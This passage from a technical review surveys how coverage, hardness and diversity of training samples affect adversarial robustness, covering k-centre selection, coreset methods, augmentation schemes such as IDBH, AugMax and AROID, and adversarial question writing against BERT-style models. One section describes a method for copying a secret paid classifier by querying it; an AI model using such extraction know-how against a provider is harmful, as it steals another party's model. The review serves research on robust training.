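| D | (5, 4) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| E | (8, 7) | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with A and adds E, which is 10 units away. It adds C next because C is then the farthest from its nearest chosen image. Every image is now within 2 units of a chosen one. B would add little because it is almost a copy of A.

The first image the algorithm added was E, the oddest of the five. In a real collection, the images farthest from the rest are likely to include failed photographs and mislabelled images, and k-centre selects these instead of more typical ones. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that k-centre can do much worse than random selection in ordinary training on ImageNet. With 30% of the images, k-centre gave 48.8% accuracy and random selection gave 66.7%.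 With 70%, both gave 72.2%, close to the 73.1% from the full dataset.

### Boundary first, then spread

k-centre selection takes no account of the decision boundary. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Public Data*, combined the two ideas. Their rule first makes a shortlist of the images closest to the boundary, then runs k-centre on the shortlist.

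In the example above, selecting two images by distance to the boundary alone gives A and B, which are nearly the same. Selecting by k-centre alone gives A and E. With a shortlist of A, B and C, the two-stage rule gives A and C, which lie near different parts of the boundary.

Pal and colleagues devised the rule for copying models. A company may sell a classifier's predictions while keeping the classifier secret. Someone can send the classifier public photographs, record its predictions and train a substitute on the photographs and predictions. Each query costs money, so the choice of photographs matters.

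DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the substitute's prediction, estimated each photograph's distance to the boundary. The k-centre stage compared the class probabilities the substitute gave to each photograph, so "spread" here refers to the predictions rather than the pictures. The shortlist was also fairly loose, since with a budget of 20,000 queries it held about a fifth of the pool of 100,000 photographs, and each of ten rounds picked 1,400 from it.

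They tried five query budgets on each of four image collections and measured how often the substitute agreed with the secret model on test images. The two-stage rule won 13 of the 20 comparisons, k-centre won five and boundary distance alone won two. The averages over the five budgets are closer than this count suggests:

| Selection rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
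| Random | 95.5% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 78.2% |
| Nearest to the boundary | 96.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| k-centre | 96.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Boundary, then k-centre | 97.3% | 80.5% | 71.7% | 81.4% |

Adding diversity to the boundary rule raised the average on all four datasets, while adding the boundary rule to k-centre helped on only two. On CIFAR-10, choosing the images nearest to the boundary was practically no better than choosing at random. This is decent evidence that boundary samples need some diversity when the aim is to imitate a classifier, but the comparison didn't measure how well the substitute models resisted attacks.

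### Why the hardest images can do worse than random ones

Controlling the mix of easy and hard images is another way to protect coverage. In ordinary training, many selection methods keep the hardest images because these supposedly contain the most information. One measure of difficulty, the forgetting score, is the number of times a network gets an image wrong after getting it right.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, found that choosing the hardest images beats random selection only when the subset is large. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the hardest 70% of images reached a clean accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for a random 70%. With 10% of the images, accuracy was 34.0% for the hardest and 79.0% for a random selection.

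Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Easy images tend to be common ones, which lie in dense parts of the data distribution. The hardest 70% still includes plenty of them, but the hardest 10% can leave dense regions empty. To measure this, they averaged the distance in latent space from each test image to the nearest image in the subset. With 70% of the data, the average distance was about the same for the hard subset (0.492) as for a random one (0.496). With 10%, it was 0.631 for the hard subset and 0.589 for the random one.

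Coverage by this measure can't fully explain the collapse. The hardest 20% of images, with an average distance of 0.580, covered the test set slightly better than a random 10% and were twice as numerous. Yet they gave an accuracy of only 62.7%, compared with 79.0% for the random subset. Zheng and colleagues point to wrong labels as another cause, since their share of the subset grows as selection concentrates on the hardest images.

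Their method, coverage-centric coreset selection, deals with both problems. It first discards the hardest share of the images. (They call this share β, but it is unrelated to the share of boundary images.) It then divides the rest into 50 bands of difficulty and gives each band an equal quota, starting with the one with the fewest images. If a band can't fill its quota, the unused places go to the remaining bands.

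Suppose we want 100 images from a set of 1,000 and use only three bands:

| Band | Available | Chosen at random | Hardest first | Equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | about 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium | 180 | about 18 | 80 | 40 |
| Easy | 800 | about 80 | 0 | 40 |

Each quota starts at 33. The hard band has only 20 images, so the method takes them all and splits the remaining 80 places between the other two bands. The subset still has more hard images than a random one would, but it no longer leaves out the easy ones.

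With 10% of CIFAR-10, equal quotas across difficulty levels alone raised accuracy from 34.0% to 59.4%, still about 20 points below random selection. Keeping only the easiest images gave 80.6%, and discarding the hardest 30% before applying the quotas gave 85.7%. At this size, the quotas help a lot, but they beat random selection only if the hardest images are discarded first. When Zheng and colleagues kept half of the dataset, discarding none of the hardest images worked best, and the quotas made almost no difference.

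The method chooses images at random within each band, so it controls their difficulty but not their similarity to one another. If a band contains mostly photographs of tabbies, the selection from it will too. All of these results are for clean accuracy with ordinary training. Hard images were much less useful in the adversarial pruning experiments, so the best share to discard may be larger there.

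Scoring the images can also take as much time as training on a subset saves. Zheng and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs to get the forgetting scores. That makes sense for someone who will reuse the subset many times, but not for a single training run. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, found that on large datasets the usual scoring methods took longer than training once on everything. They instead score a random 20% of the images and estimate the remaining scores from similar images in latent space. Training on the resulting subsets gave slightly lower accuracy, but the subsets took much less time to produce. *SubZeroCore* (2025) needs no training and combines coverage with the density of the data in a single selection rule.

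### Changing the subset during training

A training subset can be small in each epoch and still varied over the whole run. Zhou and colleagues choose a new subset every epoch, using scores that describe what the images contain. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each image with a few active features out of a very large number. One feature responds to plain backgrounds.

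An image gets a high representativeness score if it has many common features, with less credit for features found in many classes. It gets a high diversity score if it has rare features. A feature found in 10 images adds 1/10 to this score, and one found in 1,000 images adds 1/1,000. After rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1, the method ranks the images by

$$\alpha(t)\,\mathrm{Rep}(i)+\big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\,\mathrm{Div}(i)-\lambda\log\big(1+u_i(t)\big)$$

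Here *u* is the number of epochs in which training has already used the image, and α falls during training, which shifts emphasis from common features to rare ones. The last term penalizes repeated use. With the default λ of 0.2, an image used 20 times loses 0.61 points. If its combined score was 0.9, it now ranks just below an unused image with a score of 0.3.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, training on a selected 30% of the images in each epoch gave a clean accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 96.1% for the full dataset. A fixed random 30% gave 90.2%. Drawing a new random 30% every epoch gave 93.0%, and the best version of repeated random sampling gave 94.2%, so most of the selected images' advantage over a fixed subset came from changing the images between epochs.

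Tests that removed parts of the method also suggest this. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the complete method reached 79.1%. Without the penalty for repeated use, it reached 76.4%. With only the penalty, which picks the images that training has used least, it reached 78.1%. Rotating through the images therefore helped more than the two content scores together, although adding the scores still raised the result by one percentage point.

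Zhou and colleagues' most impressive result is on ImageNet, where training on 30% of the images per epoch gave 73.8% accuracy, slightly more than full training and 25 points more than k-centre. The comparison with k-centre is biased in the method's favour because the k-centre subset stayed fixed, while the changing subset could include far more than 30% of the images over the whole run. Zhou and colleagues also generally train on the full dataset for the last 15% of epochs. The ImageNet runs used as much computation as full training, so they saved no time. Training was 2.5 times faster on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 95.7%, and 1.3 times faster on TinyImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy.

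They didn't test any of these networks under attack, but they did test the effect of wrong labels, which are a particular danger in adversarial training. When they randomised 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels, accuracy after training on 30% of the data per epoch fell from 75.7% to 60.9%. This was still the highest accuracy among the methods they compared, but the drop was also the largest.

### Matching the gradient in adversarial training

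Schmidt and colleagues call data pruning in adversarial training "relatively underexplored". One of the few methods designed for it comes from Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*. Instead of covering the data, they look for a subset that would change the network's weights in nearly the same way as the full dataset:

$$\min_{S,\gamma}\;\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta\Phi(x_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta\Phi(x_j)\Big\rVert$$

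*V* is the full training set, *S* is the subset, Φ is the loss on an attacked image, and each γ is a weight given to a chosen image. The method finds the subset by attacking every training image and comparing the gradients. The network then trains on the subset for several epochs before the method selects the subset again.

A subset can match the total gradient well without being diverse. Suppose a network has only two weights, and four images have the gradients (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 0), which add up to (8, 0). The third image alone, with a weight of 4, matches this total exactly. So do the first two images with a weight of 2 each. The second choice is more varied, but the formula gives both an error of zero. The gradients of the first two images cancel in the network's second weight. They may no longer cancel after the network's weights change, which is one reason to choose a new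 subset regularly.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tried two ways of solving the problem. CRAIG matches every image to the chosen image with the most similar gradient and keeps the total mismatch small, which somewhat rewards coverage. GradMatch directly reduces the error in the total gradient. They compared the two in eight settings, with different datasets, networks and training losses, and GradMatch had the higher robust accuracy in every one, usually by less than a percentage point. Covering the gradients therefore brought no visible benefit. But both methods selected whole batches rather than single images, and each batch probably contained a fair mix of images anyway.

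The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a wide ResNet trained with PGD. Each subset is half the size of the training set, and the test attack is similar to the one used in training.

| Training data | Length of training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Standard | 86.3% | 45.5% | 2,713 |
| GradMatch, 50% | Standard | 83.5% | 42.2% | 1,364 |
| Full dataset | Half the epochs | 86.8% | 48.9% | 1,024 |
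| GradMatch, 50% | Half the epochs | 84.3% | 49.0% | 523 |

Halving the number of epochs saved more time than using GradMatch to halve the data at the standard training length. It also left the network 6.7 points more robust, probably because it reduced robust overfitting. Training time fell by more than half, so the shorter runs may have used faster hardware. Combining the two methods halved the time again with no loss of robust accuracy, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

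In the shorter runs, choosing a new subset every epoch instead of every ten epochs raised robust accuracy slightly, from 48.9% to 50.1% for CRAIG and from 49.0% to 49.8% for GradMatch. This resembles the benefit that Zhou and colleagues found from changing the images. But frequent selection also keeps the gradients up to date, so greater variety may not be the cause.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also compared GradMatch with random selection, using TRADES, and GradMatch gave lower robust error at every subset size they tried. This suggests that their gradient criterion picks useful images for adversarial training. But neither selection method measures variety, so the comparison doesn't show that the images were useful because they were varied.

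*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* includes another gradient rule as an alternative to choosing by margin. The rule measures how closely each image's gradient points in the same direction as the batch average. Images whose gradients align more closely are more likely to be attacked in training, and those whose gradients point the opposite way are never attacked. The rule's weakness, which margin selection shares, is that it scores each image separately, without checking whether the image has the same effect on the network as those already chosen. In the example with four images, the two with identical gradients would get the highest scores.

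When the method attacked 25% of the images, the gradient rule reached 32.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, only two points more than random selection and eight less than the margin rule. The differences were smaller on MNIST, where robust accuracy was 90.8% for the gradient rule, 91.3% for the margin rule and 89.0% for random selection. The CIFAR-10 figures have the same weak baselines as the margin results.

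The images it doesn't attack stay in training unaltered, which may itself reduce robustness. When Dolatabadi and colleagues tried a similar mix with ResNet-18, adding the unselected images without attacking them raised GradMatch's clean accuracy from 80.7% to 84.3% but lowered its robust accuracy from 45.2% to 40.1%. More varied training images can therefore make a network less robust if the added images aren't attacked.

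### Robustness without a diversity term

EasyCore, which keeps the easiest images, beat other coreset methods on robustness without measuring diversity. Ramesh and colleagues also compared it with random selection, using ordinary training on 60% of CIFAR-10. Under a very weak attack, with a budget of 8/2550, the model trained on EasyCore's subset was more accurate on the easier images in both the training and test sets.

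A robust network probably doesn't need an explicit diversity measure when the subset holds more than half of the data. Random selection already covers the distribution fairly well at that size, and Zheng and colleagues found that quotas then had little benefit even for clean accuracy. A 10% subset would be better for comparing varied images with repetitive ones.

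## Can training samples be both hard and varied?

Selection methods need a pool of existing images. Data augmentation instead alters each image, for example by cropping, rotating or recolouring it. Altering an image can make it easier to attack, and a wide range of alterations makes the training set more varied, so augmentation might produce samples that are both hard and varied.

Training samples can be both hard and varied, within limits. When networks trained only on CIFAR-10, varied and moderately hard alterations raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about two to four points. Almost all of this gain disappeared when networks also trained on a million or more generated images.

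For several years, augmentation seemed to do little for adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried beat early stopping. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) then reported that augmentation did help when combined with averaging the network's weights over the course of training. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) reported an improvement without weight averaging and studied which properties of an augmentation matter.

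### Measuring hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling define hardness by how much an alteration helps an attacker:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the altered test images}}$$

The researchers measured hardness with one network, adversarially trained without augmentation. It classified 46.9% of the original test images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack. Rotating every image by 15 degrees lowered this to about 30%, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a hardness of 1.56. The researchers set seven levels of hardness, from 1.04 to 3.12, and adjusted the strength of each alteration to match them. For rotation, the levels run from 3 to 31 degrees.

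By this measure, a hard alteration leaves more images misclassified or close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. But the score is an average over the whole test set, so it doesn't show which samples are near the boundary. It also comes from a network that has never trained on altered images.

The researchers built augmentations that varied more or less in the type of alteration, the part of the image it affected, or its strength, rather than giving diversity a score.

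### Changing one while holding the other fixed

To study hardness, Li and Spratling trained a small network (WRN-34-1, with about half a million weights) on CIFAR-10. Each run used one type of alteration at one hardness level. They kept diversity low by fixing which part of the image was altered when that part would normally be random.

For most types of alteration, robust overfitting shrank as hardness increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, while clean accuracy usually started falling earlier. Li and Spratling attribute this to network capacity: a moderately hard alteration makes the training images more difficult to memorise, but a very hard one leaves a small network unable to fit them at all.

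The researchers acknowledge that an alteration can count as hard under their measure without making the training set any harder to fit. One setting of the colour alteration turned photographs almost grey. This made test images easier to attack, but training on such images did not reduce overfitting compared with training without augmentation.

They then changed diversity while keeping hardness roughly constant:

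- **Type.** The network received one alteration per image, drawn at random from a pool of up to ten with similar hardness. Larger pools gave higher clean and robust accuracy, especially when the alterations were hard.
- **Location.** Cutout blanks out a square patch. A 4 × 4 patch fits in more than 800 places on a CIFAR-10 image, so random placement gives much more variety than a fixed position. It greatly improved both accuracies at nearly every level of hardness.
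- **Strength.** Some runs always used level 4, while others drew from levels 1 to 7. The wider range made networks more robust for only three types of alteration, including rotation, but raised clean accuracy for almost all of them.

This is better evidence for diversity than the experiments with β, where changing the boundary share also changed other things. But the robust accuracies were measured with PGD, and at the last epoch, after overfitting had lowered them. Early stopping may provide part of the same benefit.

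### IDBH: varied alterations of moderate hardness

Li and Spratling used these findings to design Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH). It can flip an image, crop it, change its colour or shape, and erase a random rectangle, each with its own probability. The crop step, Cropshift, trims rows and columns from the edges and moves what remains to a random position. At a strength of 8, it might trim three columns on the left, one on the right, and two rows each at the top and bottom. Li and Spratling searched a small set of probabilities and strengths and chose the combination with the highest robust accuracy.

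The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Every method also flips and crops the images. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment are general schemes that combine many alterations.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18, best checkpoint | ResNet-18, end of training | Small network, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and crop only | 48.2% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| Cutout | 49.2% | 47.8% | 45.2% |
| AutoAugment | 49.2% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
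| TrivialAugment | 48.8% | 48.6% | 42.1% |
| IDBH | 50.7% | 50.0% | 46.2% |

IDBH gained 7.5 points at the end of training but only 2.5 at the best checkpoint, so early stopping alone would have given most of the 7.5 points. The 2.5-point gain is still a real improvement, and clean accuracy also rose by 1.5 points. On SVHN, the gain at the best checkpoint was seven points.

AutoAugment slightly improved ResNet-18 but lowered the small network's robust accuracy by 2.5 points. This fits the explanation that the right hardness depends on the network's capacity. However, the comparison favours IDBH because Li and Spratling tuned IDBH and Cutout separately for each network but left AutoAugment at its published settings. This tuning can affect the results, since the best patch size for Cutout was 8 × 8 on the small network and 20 × 20 on ResNet-18.

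They also explain why earlier results for AutoAugment conflicted. Another team had reported that it greatly improved robustness, but had measured robustness with PGD. Under AutoAttack, the final network trained with AutoAugment was only half a point better than the best checkpoint trained with flips and crops.

IDBH also combines well with other methods. With weight averaging and AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training, it brought a wide ResNet to 58.2%, not far below the 59.5% an earlier team reached with half a million extra photographs. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) used IDBH as its main augmentation and found it effective.

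### AugMax: random operations, adversarial mixing

IDBH chooses its alterations at random. AugMax, the method behind the feature plot that shows PGD images crowded around class boundaries, uses random choice to make samples varied and an attack to make them hard.

It builds on AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image. AugMax creates a training image in four steps:

1. It picks one to three operations at random for each of three chains. One chain might rotate the image, another might shear it and reduce its number of colours, and a third might invert its bright pixels.
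2. It applies each chain to a separate copy of the original image.
3. It blends the three copies using weights *w*, then blends the result with the original using a further weight *m*.
4. It adjusts *w* and *m* by gradient ascent, usually for ten steps, to raise the network's loss.

AugMix leaves out the last step and draws the weights at random. AugMax instead looks for

$$m^*,w^*=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\;L\big(f(g(x;m,w)),\,y\big)$$

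where *g* is the blended image, *m* lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in *w* are positive and add up to 1. Suppose all three copies start with equal weight and the network finds the one with inverted pixels hardest to recognise. The gradient then shifts weight towards that copy. The network trains on both the original and the blend, with an extra term that encourages similar predictions for both.

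The attack in AugMax controls only three numbers, which are *m* and two of the three mixing weights, because the weights must add up to 1. PGD can adjust 3,072 values in the same image. An AugMax image may look very different from the original, but the attack only controls how to mix copies that were already generated at random.

Haotao Wang and colleagues tested AugMax mainly on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. With a ResNeXt network, accuracy was 71.7% after standard training, 89.1% with AugMix and 92.1% with AugMax. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore came from the random variety that AugMix provides.

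Part of the last step came from a new normalisation layer designed for very varied images. When another network used this layer for both methods, AugMax led AugMix by only 0.9 points.

They also varied what the attack could control. These figures are for CIFAR-100-C with ResNet-18:

| Training method | What the attack controls | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 48.5% |
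| AugMix | Nothing | 62.7% |
| AugMax | Mixing weights | 64.0% |
| AdvMix | Settings such as rotation angle | 56.9% |
| AdvMax | Settings and mixing weights | 38.7% |
| PGD training | Every pixel, within a budget | 47.7% |
| AugMix plus PGD | Every pixel, within a budget | 51.4% |

A small amount of adversarial selection helped slightly, but more of it did harm. Li and Spratling cite AugMax as an argument for maximising both hardness and diversity, whereas they advise limiting hardness. The AdvMax results suggest that limiting hardness matters for corrupted images too.

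These results don't show that AugMax protects against adversarial examples with a small perturbation budget. Its other tests used a newly collected set of photographs and an attack that rotates and shifts images. AugMax's accuracy under that attack was 63.2%, compared with 54.3% for AugMix, but the attack tried only ten transformations per image. Fog and rotation are also very different from a change that adjusts every pixel to fool one particular network. PGD training is designed to resist such changes, yet it did slightly worse than standard training on the corrupted images in the table.

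### AROID: choosing alterations for each image

IDBH applies the same rules to every image throughout training. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) instead trains a second network, the policy model, to choose alterations for each image. The policy model has four outputs, for flipping, cropping, changing colour or shape, and erasing. Each output gives a probability to every available operation and strength, and AROID draws one option from each output.

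The policy model learns from a score that rewards vulnerability but penalises unnatural images:

$$\big[L(\hat x')-L(\hat x)\big]-\lambda\,\big[L_0(\hat x)-L_0(x)\big]$$

Here *x̂* is the altered image and *x̂′* is its attacked version. *L* is the loss of the network being trained, and *L*₀ is the loss of a fixed network trained only on unaltered images. The first bracket measures how much damage an attack does after the alteration. The second measures how far the alteration has moved the image from ordinary photographs.

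Suppose an attack raises the loss from 0.8 to 2.0 after a mild rotation, and the rotation itself raises the fixed network's loss from 0.1 to 1.1. With λ = 0.3, the score is 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.9. With a heavy distortion, the attack might raise the loss by 1.4 and the distortion itself might raise the fixed network's loss by 3.0, giving a score of 1.4 − 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.5. AROID would therefore favour the rotation. Like boundary weighting, the method favours images where the network is weak, but it also penalises images that no longer resemble the data.

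A separate term keeps the choices varied by penalising very low or very high probabilities. If the crop output has 16 options, their average probability is 6.25%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty for convolutional networks starts below about 5.6% or above 25%. The term measures how varied the alterations are, not how varied the resulting images are.

AROID trains its policy model by trying several alterations of the same image, typically eight, and making those that score above average more likely to be chosen. Ordinary gradients can't train the policy model because many image operations aren't differentiable. AROID updates it every few training steps, so its choices can change as the network learns.

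On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.3% with flips and crops, 55.3% with IDBH and 55.9% with AROID. AROID also had the highest robust accuracy in four other combinations of dataset and network. With ResNet-18, however, it was almost level with IDBH (50.6% and 50.5%). AROID's search took 9.5 hours on one A100 processor, compared with 413 hours for IDBH, so its clearest advantage with ResNet-18 is search time.

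These comparisons don't show how much it helps to tailor alterations to each image, because AROID also chooses from a much larger set of options. A more useful comparison draws alterations uniformly from AROID's own set. On ResNet-18, this added variety alone raised robust accuracy from 48.2% with flips and crops to 49.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. AROID's learned choices added another 1.4 points of robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy to 84.7%, higher than with either uniform draws or flips and crops.

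Li and colleagues also removed one part of the objective at a time. Robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points without the reward for vulnerability and by 1.2 points without the penalty for unnatural images, so limiting how hard the samples were mattered at least as much as making them hard.

Without the diversity term, robust accuracy fell from 50.6% to 22.5% because the search for alterations failed. The policy model put all its probability on a few alterations, so training could no longer test whether the others worked. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that diversity itself improves robustness. Strengthening the term once it was present brought no clear benefit.

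### When some classes have few photographs

In many real image collections, a few classes have plenty of photographs and the rest have very few. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest.

Their basic method corrects for class size by adding the logarithm of a class's image count to its score during training. For an image of the rarest class, the uncorrected score for that class must then exceed the score for the most common class by log 50, or about 3.9, for the two to tie after the correction. With ResNet-18, this method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.8% to 31.8%. GAIRAT, which doesn't correct for class size, reached 20.4%.

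Adding RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations from a set of 14, raised the figure from 31.8% to 34.2%, a smaller gain than correcting the imbalance had given. Augmentation helped the rare classes most. Cats remained the least robust class, although they had many more images than the rarer classes.

To see why RandAugment helped, Yue and colleagues restricted it to one operation at a time. Only the contrast change improved robustness, while inverting bright pixels and two automatic adjustments of contrast and brightness clearly reduced it. They then tried randomly chosen sets of operations, and robustness rose as the sets grew.

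The failures of single operations are hard to interpret because each of those runs altered every training image with the same operation. A network trained only on photographs with inverted highlights has no ordinary photographs to learn from, so the problem may have been poor coverage rather than low diversity.

In a more convincing test, Yue and colleagues removed the three harmful operations and then put them back in different combinations. Robust accuracy was 32.1% without them, between 32.5% and 32.8% with one, between 33.0% and 33.5% with two, and 34.2% with all three. The operations that did harm alone therefore helped in a mixture. But unlike Li and Spratling, Yue and colleagues didn't hold hardness fixed, so the added operations may also have helped by making the training images harder.

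Single methods outside RandAugment did help. Cutout alone reached 33.4%, probably because its patch can appear in many places. One type of alteration can therefore provide a lot of variety.

Other researchers have also found that complex alterations work best alongside simple ones. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five methods and reported that newer ones improved robustness only when combined with classical augmentations such as flips and rotations, and could reduce robustness when used alone. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on one simply altered version of each image and several heavily altered ones. The simple version keeps the network accurate on images like the originals, which the network might otherwise lack the capacity to learn.

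### Varied photographs and varied attacks

Augmentation changes the images that an attack starts from. Researchers can also vary the attacks themselves, which may help the network resist more directions of attack around each photograph but adds no new kinds of photograph.

Adversarial distributional training, which Yinpeng Dong and co-authors proposed in 2020, aims for varied attacks. PGD looks for one harmful change to an image. This method looks for a probability distribution *p* over many harmful changes:

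$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p)\Big]$$

The entropy 𝓗 is high when the distribution is spread out. Without this term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the most damaging change, and the problem would be the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The weight λ therefore sets the trade-off between damage and variety.

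Dong and co-authors reported that networks trained this way were more robust than PGD-trained ones under the attacks they tried. But the method also searches for harmful changes differently from PGD, so variety may not be the only reason for the greater robustness.

LRAT's results are less encouraging, since training on two kinds of attack only matched plain adversarial training when tested with AutoAttack. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from learning a distribution, because using two attacks is a cruder way to add variety and LRAT also reweights the images.

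### What augmentation adds to generated data

The main evidence against elaborate augmentation comes from training with generated images. Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a million images generated by a diffusion model and compared six augmentation methods.

| Augmentation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and crop only | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
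| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| CutMix, which pastes in part of another image | 91.08% | 62.81% |

No method beat flips and crops under attack. Five repeats of the flip-and-crop run varied by about 0.12 points, so the small deficits for Cutout and IDBH may be noise, but those for AutoAugment and CutMix are probably real. The comparison had no run without augmentation, so it doesn't show that flips and crops are unnecessary.

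Better settings might have helped IDBH, because its settings came from experiments without generated data and the best hardness depends on the network and the task. AROID avoids this problem by adjusting its choices during training, but it also gained little. When Li and colleagues added it to training with 50 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.4% to 63.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

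They explain that AROID works by reducing robust overfitting, which generated data had already mostly removed. This fits how often each image appears in training. Without generated data, the network trains on each CIFAR-10 photograph 400 times in 400 epochs, and augmentation makes those repeats less alike. With a million generated images, it trains on each original only about 120 times and each generated image far less often, so augmentation has fewer repeats to vary.

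But limited capacity could also explain the result. A network trained on a large pool of generated images no longer fits all of them, and Li and Spratling found that harder alterations stop helping at that point. Augmentation should help a larger network if the smaller one can't fit anything harder, but it should add little if the generated data already supply the variety.

Augmentation helped about as much when Li and colleagues added half a million real photographs to CIFAR-10 as it did without them, even though the photographs contain plenty of variety. With the extra photographs, AROID raised robust accuracy from 58.0% to 61.5%, and from 58.7% to 62.6% in a longer run with larger batches.

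Overfitting may not fully explain this gain. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with a similar number of extra photographs, robust accuracy peaked only near the end of training, which left little time for overfitting, although they used a different network and training schedule. The extra photographs also have predicted labels, some of which are wrong, and may match the CIFAR-10 classes less closely than images generated for a requested class. Networks trained on these photographs started four or five points below those trained on generated images, so augmentation may have had more room to improve them.

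The CIFAR-10 results, from 32 × 32 pixel images, may exaggerate how far generated data can replace augmentation on larger photographs. On ImageNet, AROID raised robust accuracy from 36.2% to 40.4% at a budget of 4/255, without generated images in training. Li and colleagues cite a study in which adding more than about 1.2 million synthetic images made ImageNet classifiers worse at 256 × 256 pixels and above, though further images kept helping at 64 × 64. They suggest that larger generated images may be less realistic or more biased.

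## Is text written to fool a model less varied than ordinary text?

Augmentation and PGD alter existing images by fixed rules. With text, researchers can instead use adversarial data collection, in which they pay people to write new examples that make a model err and then train on them. This could make the training set less varied, because writers may keep returning to whatever the model does badly, or more varied, because they have to be inventive.

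Two studies from 2021 had different results. In a question-answering trial, writers who tried to fool a model avoided some common kinds of question, and networks trained on the questions that fooled it did worse on most other test sets. In a study with 20 rounds of writing, text written to fool a regularly updated model was slightly more varied than ordinary text and more useful for training.

### How people collect a model's errors

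A writer reads a short passage, types a question about it and marks the answer in the passage. A model answers the question immediately, and the writer earns a bonus if the model is wrong. Other people then check some or all of the questions, because a question with no proper answer would fool any model.

Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1950. The model easily answers "When did the bridge open?", so the writer tries "What happened eighteen years after the bridge opened?" If the model gets that wrong, the writer has a good reason to ask the same kind of question about the next passage.

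Questions written to fool a model are like boundary samples in that both depend on that particular model's weaknesses. Many of the questions can also target the same weakness, just as a ranking by margin can include many similar tabbies.

A boundary sample is usually a photograph that the network still classifies correctly, though narrowly. A question written to fool a model succeeds when the model gets it wrong, perhaps with great confidence, so it more closely resembles the misclassified images that GAIRAT weights most heavily. Writers also have no perturbation budget, and they can add kinds of examples that the training set lacks, which reweighting cannot do.

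### The question-answering trial

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT and another ELECTRA, two language models that the team had trained to answer questions. The third wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. All three groups drew on the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw. Writers earned 75 cents per passage, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five questions doubled the pay for that passage.

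The team then built three training sets with the same number of questions on each passage. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. Three random questions on that passage from the group trying to fool BERT went into the second, and three random ordinary questions on it went into the third. Each set had about 11,300 questions on the same passages, so neither size nor subject matter can explain the differences between them.

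The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, calculated from the reported scores. The adversarial tests are three sets of questions that people wrote in an earlier project to fool models. The other tests are twelve existing question-answering datasets.

| Network trained | Tests | Questions that fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
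|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | Other | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | Other | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | Other | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

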